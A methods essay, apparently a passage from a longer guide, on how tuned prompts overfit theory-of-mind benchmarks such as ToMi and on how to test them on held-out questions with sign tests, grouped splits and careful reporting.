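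In some ToMi stories, someone leaves before an object moves. An experimenter who had read only the errors on those stories might add to the prompt, "If a character leaves the room, answer with the object's first location." This rule would fix all of those errors but fail on any story where the character comes back in time to see the move.

*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) studied this kind of revision by having GPT-5 rewrite prompts for two smaller models. GPT-5 saw every question that each model had missed. One task was to decide whether a statement is hearsay under US law, which depends on whether it was made out of court and what it is supposed to prove. GPT-5 replaced the original one-sentence instruction with a six-step procedure that included common exceptions and a warning about when not to apply them.

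With the new prompt, GPT-4.1 Mini went from 19 to 24 correct answers on 25 validation questions. On 49 test questions, it went only from 35 to 36, because the procedure fixed seven answers and broke six. Someone reading the procedure could easily take it for a real improvement, since nothing in it looks like a trick.

Across 17 runs that produced a new prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the validation questions and 5.2 on the test questions. From the second round, GPT-5 also received results showing how its changes had affected performance on the validation questions, and in many runs the validation score decided which version to keep. The 2.7-point gap therefore reflects both rules that fit particular validation questions and luck in which version was selected.

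The damage can be much worse when there are very few examples. *BayesPO* (2026) describes an optimizer that revised prompts using six examples per task. On one task, the revised prompt included a length restriction that probably suited the six examples, and test accuracy fell from 81% to 49%. On another, the optimizer corrected a prompt that specified the wrong letter of a word, and accuracy rose from 10% to 63%. The optimizer could not reliably distinguish the two cases, because the fit to the six examples improved in both.

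According to *TextReg* (2026), overfitted prompts often grow longer as they collect narrow instructions, and a prompt can do well on held-out questions from the same source but still fail on harder or slightly different ones. For example, ToMi's rule that everyone knows where an object starts out would pass a held-out check on ToMi because it holds in every story there. It could mislead a model on a test where characters know only what they have seen.

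### Test questions in the prompt

The most direct way to raise the score is to put the test's own questions and answers in the prompt, so the model only has to look up the answer. Few experimenters would do this on purpose, but it can happen by accident when the person or program writing the prompt has access to the test questions.

Mitra and Mahmud measured the effect on 64 hearsay questions, using an earlier version of their optimizer:

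| Prompt | Correct out of 64 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 44 | 68.8% |
| After tuning, with the test questions held out | 47 | 73.4% |
| After tuning, with the test questions shown to the optimizer | 61 | 95.3% |

Tuning the prompt on 30 other questions gained three correct answers, which could easily be luck, while showing GPT-5 the test questions gained 17. A reader who saw only the 95.3% score might think the prompt had taught the model hearsay law.

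Each kind of run was done only once, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but luck is unlikely to explain a difference of 14 questions out of 64. The experiment also doesn't show whether GPT-5 put disguised versions of the questions in the prompt or wrote rules narrow enough to settle them one by one. Similar tuning happens in real research. Mitra and Mahmud report that, in an earlier study of the same task, one round of revisions drew on errors from the held-out questions.

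In the main experiments, Mitra and Mahmud told GPT-5 not to reuse the situation from any question it had seen, even with different people, because the smaller model would recognize the story. They also searched the final prompts for any eight-word sequence from the datasets. Sixteen of the 19 prompts had none, and the other three had only a stock mathematical phrase or a pattern of true/false options. This kind of search cannot find paraphrases, so they relied on the instruction alone to prevent those.

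Near copies are especially hard to avoid on ToMi because a program generates the stories from templates. If a prompt includes the tangerine story as a solved example, with Mia renamed Anna and the tangerine changed to a lemon, the test may well contain another story with the same sequence of moves. The example might teach the model the test's conventions or just give it a pattern to copy. The same doubt applies to Llama-3.1-8B's gain on HiToM when Saxena and colleagues included solved questions from the same group of stories in its prompt.

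### Studies that found little or no loss

Some tuned prompts do just as well on new questions. The best-known example is Medprompt, a method that Microsoft researchers developed for GPT-4 on medical exams. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) set aside a random 20% of each of nine datasets before starting and did not look at it until the method was final. Average accuracy was 90.6% on the questions used in development and 91.3% on the untouched ones. Accuracy was higher on the untouched questions in six of the nine datasets.

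Li, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Contrastive Prompts*, also found little overfitting. They tested their optimizer on Big-Bench Hard, where Yang and colleagues had found gaps of 5 to 20%. On the two tasks where they set aside validation questions, accuracy on the tuning questions was similar to or lower than accuracy on the validation questions.

A third study, *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026), refined prompts for extracting information from hospital discharge notes. It reports only small differences between the 150 notes used for refinement and 150 held-out notes. However, it measured how well the outputs from different prompts agreed. Different prompts can produce the same wrong output, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of accuracy would be.

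Medprompt probably got its result largely because its changes don't depend on the details of any particular test question. For each question, the method finds five similar ones in separate training data, shows GPT-4 its own worked solutions to them, and takes a vote over five attempts with the options in different orders. Nori and colleagues also tried the finished method on eight datasets outside the original nine, including law, accounting and nursing exams. It beat a plain prompt by an average of 7.3 points there, almost the same as the 7.1 points on the medical sets.

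The number of questions helps too. Two of the medical datasets have more than 1,000 questions each, so luck probably had little effect on the selection. But the untouched portions were only 20% of each dataset. For a dataset of 500 questions, that is 100 questions, and a score on those has a standard error of about 4 points. The average over all nine datasets is steadier and gives good evidence against a large loss, but a loss of a point or two could still have gone unnoticed.

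Li and colleagues' method discourages narrow rules in a different way. It picks three mistakes at a time and asks a model for a reason common to all of them, without names, numbers or other details. A rule that explains three mistakes is more likely to hold elsewhere than a rule that explains one. The method repeats this step for a total of ten times, then asks the model what distinguishes the better prompts from the worse ones.

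The two optimizers may also differ less than they seem to. Li and colleagues base their conclusion on curves of accuracy across iterations. Such curves would show whether new prompts tend to overfit the tuning questions, but luck in selection shows up mainly in the best-scoring prompt. Yang and colleagues plotted similar curves for their own optimizer, and validation accuracy also rose and fell with tuning accuracy. They argue that overfitting does little harm if all prompts overfit to a similar extent, since the best prompt on the tuning questions will still be among the best on new ones. This is a reasonable defense of choosing the best-scoring prompt, but it doesn't make the tuning score a fair estimate of accuracy on new questions.

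A prompt can also be a real improvement and still have an inflated score. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), an optimizer picked a prompt using only 24 validation tasks. On 500 new tasks about different topics, the prompt raised the average reward from 0.702 to 0.781, a clear gain but smaller than the one on the 24 tasks.

None of these experiments used social reasoning tests. Luck in picking the best-scoring prompt should work the same way on any test, since it depends only on the number of questions, the number of prompts and how often the prompts give different answers. It is harder to predict how badly narrow rules will transfer to new questions. They may transfer better on ToMi, where the stories all follow the same few conventions, than on SocialIQA, where each question is about a different situation.

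### GPT-4's 81% on ToMi

*Evaluating GPT-4 Theory of Mind Capabilities* reports 81% accuracy on 400 questions with a prompt that its authors revised after reading GPT-4's early mistakes. They do not say whether those mistakes came from the same 400 questions or how many versions of the prompt they tried, and they do not report a score on held-out questions.

The inflation is probably modest. Choosing among 20 similar versions on the same 400 questions would have added 2 to 4 points by luck, while the lead over earlier work was about 11 points. The six assumptions in the prompt are also general. For example, "The list of events is complete" applies to every ToMi story. The prompt would probably score close to 81% on new ToMi questions, though nobody has checked.

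The two higher reported figures, 87.3% and 97.5%, need more caution because both come from giving special treatment to the questions GPT-4 missed.

GPT-4 missed 68 of the first 350 questions, a score of 80.6%. Labenz and his co-author blamed the answer key for 27 of those misses and removed them, which raised the score to 87.3% (282/323). They did not check the key for the 282 questions GPT-4 got right, and said so when a reader asked whether GPT-4 had ever given the same wrong answer as the key.

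A check like this can only raise the score, because GPT-4 keeps any mark it got by matching a faulty key. The effect here is probably small. Mousavi and colleagues found faulty keys in 8.3% of the ToMi questions they audited. At that rate, about 29 of the 350 questions would have faulty keys, and 27 had already turned up among the misses. Even if another ten were among the correct answers, removing them would lower the score only to 272/313, or 86.9%.

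Removing only the flawed questions that a model missed would inflate its score more on a test with many flawed questions. In the same audit, GPT-4 scored 81% on SocialIQA and 90% after the auditors removed all the flawed questions. If they had removed only the flawed questions that GPT-4 missed, it would have scored about 92%.

The 97.5% comes from an experiment in which Labenz and his co-author replaced the characters, objects and places with single letters to remove odd details such as the cupboard in the crawlspace. "The peach is in the cupboard" became "The R is in the X". They reran only the missed questions in this form, and accuracy rose by ten points. They took this as a sign that GPT-4 is good at reasoning about beliefs but weak at making sense of absurd scenes.

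But GPT-4 would have got some of those questions right on a second try anyway, since 48% of its answers were right when they reran 20 missed questions unchanged. If that rate held for all 41 misses with a valid key, about 20 would come out right with no help from the letters:

| Treatment of the 41 valid misses | Correct out of 323 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers kept | 282 | 87.3% |
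| Rerun once with no change (estimate) | about 302 | about 93% |
| Rerun with letters | 315 | 97.5% |

Rerunning alone could therefore account for about six of the ten points. The letters probably helped too, because 33 recoveries out of 41 would be very unlikely if each question had only a 48% chance of recovery.

The 48% is based on just 20 questions, so it could easily be 10 or 15 points off. It may also be too high. Two runs of the same prompt should get about the same score on average, so about as many answers should change from wrong to right as from right to wrong. But in a sample of 20 questions that GPT-4 had got right, 97% of the reruns were also right. At that rate, a rerun would lose about 8 of the 282 right answers, while the 48% rate implies it would correct about 20 of the 41 wrong ones. If the true number is closer to 8 in both directions, rerunning the misses would raise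 the score only to about 90%, and more of the improvement would be due to the letters.

A larger sample of reruns would settle that, but 97.5% would still not be a fair score for the letter version, because nobody ran that version on the 282 questions GPT-4 already got right. Letters could make some of those questions harder. They are easier to mix up than names, and "The R is in the X" doesn't show which letter is an object and which is a container. If the letters made GPT-4 miss 5% of those questions, accuracy would drop from 97.5% to about 93%.

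## Testing a prompt on questions it has not seen

A held-out set gives a fair estimate of a prompt's accuracy only if researchers settle the prompt and the scoring before they look at the model's results on that set.

### Six steps in order

1. Check the answer key before seeing any model's answers, to avoid the one-sided check that produced GPT-4's 87.3% on ToMi. Any corrections should apply to every prompt alike.
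2. Split the questions into a development set and a held-out set, keeping all questions about one story together. A rule written to fix one ToMi question could otherwise help with the other five about the same story.
3. Score the old prompt on the held-out set before any tuning, and save its outputs unread. An experimenter who waits until the new prompt is ready may be tempted to pick a weak baseline, or to rerun it until it does badly. Mitra and Mahmud scored their starting prompts first and used the results only for the final comparison.
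4. Tune on the development set only. Here the experimenter can read every mistake and try any number of prompts. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises recording what changed in each version, why, and how the results changed.
5. Freeze the prompt, the extraction rule, the token limit and the model version, and write down what will count as an improvement. A more forgiving extraction rule or a higher limit can raise a score by itself, so the old prompt must get the same ones. The saved outputs make it easy to apply a new extraction rule to the old prompt, but a new token limit means running it again.
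6. Run the held-out set once and report the result, whatever it is. If the experimenter reads the mistakes, revises the prompt and tries again, the held-out set has become a development set.

In *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2026) argue against keeping test questions and prompt writing separate, a practice they see as left over from when changing a model was slow. In their system, users add the failures they find to a growing test set and revise the prompt to fix them. In a study with 16 people, the system led to more detailed instructions and larger test sets than a simpler tool did. The method is useful for building a development set and catching revisions that break earlier cases, but it does not replace a held-out set.

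### Splitting stories that share a template

A random split is weak for ToMi because so many of its stories share a template. Without the names and the line about the apple, the tangerine story looks like this:

> Person 1 enters room 1. Persons 2 and 3 enter room 2. The object is in container 1. Person 2 leaves room 2. Person 3 moves the object to container 2. Person 2 enters room 1.

Stories with this structure all have the same answers, apart from the names. If the test contains ten such stories and each is equally likely to go into the development set or the held-out set, the probability that all ten end up in the same set is 1 in 512. The held-out set will therefore almost certainly contain near copies of development stories, and a prompt fitted to this pattern will appear to work on new questions.

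To split the stories by template, a short script can replace names, rooms, objects and containers with numbered labels, remove irrelevant lines, and group the stories that become identical. All the stories in a group then go into the same set. Each set needs both true-belief and false-belief stories. If the held-out stories were all about people who missed a move, a prompt that made the model always name the original location would get a high score.

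Testing on another dataset is stricter. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) trained small models on generated stories like those in HiToM. The training had no fourth-order questions, but the tests included 600 of them, along with two other datasets, ToMi and ExploreToM.

Testing a prompt on a held-out belief order may not be enough. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025), a model trained only on HiToM's third-order questions scored 70.0% on that order and 72.5% on the fourth. Yet the paper concludes that such training does not produce a theory of mind that transfers to other tests. Training changes the model, so it may overfit more than prompting does, but success on a neighboring order is weak evidence of generalization in either case.

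A prompt's score can also drop on another dataset only because ToMi's rules do not hold there. The experimenter can replace those rules with the new test's rules and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged, as long as they decide to do so before the run.

### Comparing two prompts question by question

Suppose the held-out set has 200 questions, each about a different story. The old prompt gets 150 right and the new one gets 160, a gain of five points:

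| | New prompt right | New prompt wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt right | 142 | 8 |
| Old prompt wrong | 18 | 32 |

The prompts have the same result on 174 questions, so the comparison depends on the other 26. The new prompt fixed 18 errors and caused 8. If the prompts were equally good, each of these 26 questions would be like a coin flip. An exact sign test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven in either direction:

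p = 2 × P(18 or more heads in 26 flips) ≈ 0.08

Two equally good prompts would differ by at least this much about one time in 13, so the gain is only weak evidence that the new prompt is better. With 36 fixes and 16 new errors on 400 questions, the gain would still be five points, but p would be 0.008.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing results question by question because models tend to find the same questions hard. Treating the two scores here as if they came from different sets of questions gives the gain a standard error of 4.2 points. Pairing the answers reduces it to 2.5. (The usual 95% interval then runs from about 0 to 10 points. This looks slightly better than the sign test because it relies on an approximation that is rough with only 26 changed answers.)

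Miller also advises working out in advance how many questions a test needs. If the prompts differ on 13% of questions, as here, and the true gain is five points, the test needs a little over 400 questions for an 80% chance of getting p below 0.05.

The net gain alone is not enough to judge a new prompt. In one of Mitra and Mahmud's experiments, new prompts corrected 31 wrong answers to exam questions but made 23 right answers wrong, a net gain of 8. In another experiment, which tested instruction following, a new prompt corrected 12 responses and made 2 wrong, a net gain of 10. The net gains are similar, but a sign test gives p of about 0.34 for the exam questions and 0.01 for instruction following.

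### Why 16 scenarios run 20 times are not 320 questions

The 320 replies that Moghaddam and Honey collected for each prompt are not independent, because a scenario that is hard on one run is usually hard on the next.

In an extreme case, a model gets the same 12 scenarios right and the same 4 wrong on every repeat. Its score is 75%, and treating the 320 replies as independent gives a standard error of 2.4 points. The correct figure is about 11 points, because the repeats add no information and the uncertainty comes from which 16 scenarios the experimenters wrote.

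In general, with *n* questions and *K* runs of each, the standard error is

√((*B* + *W*/*K*) / *n*)

where *B* is the variance between questions and *W* is the average variance between runs of the same question. More runs reduce only the second part. In an example that Miller uses, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, so *B* is 1/12 and *W* is 1/6. Applied to 16 scenarios, this gives:

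| Design | Standard error, points |
|---|---|
| 16 scenarios, 1 run each | 12.5 |
| 16 scenarios, 20 runs each | 7.6 |
| 16 scenarios, unlimited runs | 7.2 |
| 320 scenarios, 1 run each | 2.8 |

A sound analysis averages the 20 runs of each scenario and then compares the prompts on the 16 pairs of averages. If there are no ties, a sign test gives p below 0.05 only when the new prompt does better on at least 13 of the 16, which a large improvement can still achieve.

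Repeated runs remove some of the noise that remains in a paired comparison. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that combining repeated runs with pairing can reveal differences several times smaller. Setting the temperature to zero is a poor substitute for repeated runs. Miller warns that it can change the model's accuracy and increase the variance between questions.

Several questions about one story don't give independent results, and neither do several runs of one question. On DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 points for one model's score when treating the questions as independent, and 1.34 when accounting for the shared passages. Rewordings of a question should also be grouped, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions when estimating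 uncertainty. The Python library *evalci* (2026) handles paired and grouped results.

### Gains that disappeared on new cases

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), the procedure exposed a false improvement. The study tested whether a model could detect that an AI-written clinical note had left out something from the consultation. It used pairs of notes that were identical except that one lacked a fact. The score was the share of pairs in which the model rated the incomplete note lower, with ties counting half, so guessing would give 50%.

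They used GEPA, the optimizer that Hu and Tang had tested, to rewrite two prompts. One checked a list of facts against the note, and the other judged the note as a whole. Pairs from the same consultation share a transcript, so they split the data by consultation: 45 for learning from mistakes, 20 for choosing among rewrites and 47 held out. They had already scored the original prompts on the held-out consultations, and they tested each winning rewrite there once, at the end:

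| Prompt | Gain on 20 consultations | Pairs improved and worsened | Gain on 47 held-out consultations | Pairs improved and worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks a list of facts | +5.2 points | 8 and 3 (p = 0.23) | −2.3 points | 8 and 13 (p = 0.38) |
| Judges the whole note | +7.3 points | 13 and 10 (p = 0.68) | +0.4 points | 40 and 36 (p = 0.73) |

Both gains could have been luck, even on the 20 consultations used to choose the rewrites. A reader could not have known this from the new prompts alone. The rewritten fact-checking prompt grew from 564 to 3,183 characters, and Fox and colleagues call its instructions good advice.

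The held-out result is stronger evidence against the rewritten fact-checking prompt than against the rewritten whole-note prompt. For the fact-checking prompt, the 95% interval runs from −7.4 to +2.7 points, which rules out a gain of 5.2. For the whole-note prompt, it runs from −12.6 to +13.3, so a real gain of seven points is still possible. Three runs of the original whole-note prompt on the same held-out pairs scored 53.1%, 62.2% and 64.9%, so a difference of 0.4 points is too small to distinguish from variation between runs.

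The study also shows why the token limit should be checked before tuning starts: a tight limit can make a good prompt look ineffective. During the searches, the model being tuned had no separate reasoning and could write at most 1,024 tokens. An earlier search had produced a prompt that told the model to list the facts in the transcript and then check each one, which takes space. This prompt scored 54.6% on the held-out pairs under the original settings, and 66.9% when Fox and colleagues allowed the model to reason.

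### After the held-out set has been used

Reusing a held-out set can be as misleading as having none. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They labeled 20,000 made-up examples by coin flip, so no method could predict new labels with more than 50% accuracy. They then split the examples in half and looked for features that seemed to predict the label in both halves. A classifier built from 500 of these features scored over 63% on the held-out half. Adding sentences to a prompt and keeping those that raise the held-out score is the same mistake.

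The simplest remedy is to move the used questions to the development set and get new ones. For ToMi, a program can generate more stories, preferably from new templates. For a test written by people, such as SocialIQA, the experimenter can set aside several batches of questions at the start and use a new one for each final test.

Dwork and colleagues offer an alternative, a program named Thresholdout that stands between the experimenter and the held-out set. Adapted to prompts, it would work as follows:

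1. The program compares a prompt's development score with its held-out score.
2. If the gap is below a threshold, such as four points with some random noise added, it reports only the development score.
3. If the gap is larger, it reports the held-out score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget is used up, it stops answering.

The experimenter learns almost nothing about the held-out questions unless a prompt has overfitted, and so has little information for tuning prompts to those questions. In the experiment with random labels, this prevented the false 63% result.

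However, Thresholdout needs far more questions than most social reasoning tests have. That experiment used 10,000 held-out examples. With 200 questions in each set and 80% accuracy, the two scores would differ by more than four points about a third of the time by chance, which would soon use up the budget. Under the formula in the proof, it would take about 4.5 million questions to guarantee with 95% confidence that the reported scores of 20 prompts are within five points of the truth, with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues do not intend the proof's settings for direct use, but 200 questions are clearly too few.

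Another result in the same paper is more practical for small tests. Suppose the experimenter has used the held-out set three times and learned only whether each prompt passed or failed. There are at most 2³ = 8 possible sequences of results, so multiplying the next p-value by 8 corrects for what the experimenter learned. The p-value of 0.08 from the earlier example would become about 0.6. This correction is strict, and it does not work if the experimenter has seen exact scores or individual mistakes, which reveal much more.

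### What to report

No standard format exists yet. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), NIST, the US standards agency, describes consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) recommends publishing the prompts, generation settings and extraction rules, and stating how much prompt engineering was done and on which models and test sets.

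A filled-in report for the 200-question example might look like this, with invented figures:

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out questions | 200, from 200 stories | the same |
| Answer rate | 92.0% (184/200) | 97.0% (194/200) |
| Accuracy among answered questions | 81.5% (150/184) | 82.5% (160/194) |
| Overall accuracy | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Errors fixed and caused | – | 18 and 8 (p = 0.08) |
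| Outputs cut off by the token limit | 11 | 3 |
| Overall accuracy, range over 5 reruns | 74.0–76.5% | 78.5–81.0% |
| Overall accuracy, range over 5 rewordings | 72.0–77.0% | 76.0–81.5% |
| Prompts tried on the development set | 1 | 24 |
| Accuracy on the development set | 76.0% | 86.5% |

The reruns and rewordings don't break the rule of running the held-out set once if the experimenter plans them in advance and does not pick the best one. The main score should come from the frozen prompt's first run. The report should also mention any questions left out. Mitra and Mahmud, for example, excluded a few questions that the model's provider had blocked, but another experimenter might have counted them as wrong answers.

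In this example, most of the gain comes from answering more questions. If accuracy among answered questions had stayed at 81.5%, the higher answer rate would have raised overall accuracy to 79.1%. The new prompt produced ten more answers than the old one and eight fewer cut-off outputs, so a higher token limit might have helped the old prompt almost as much.
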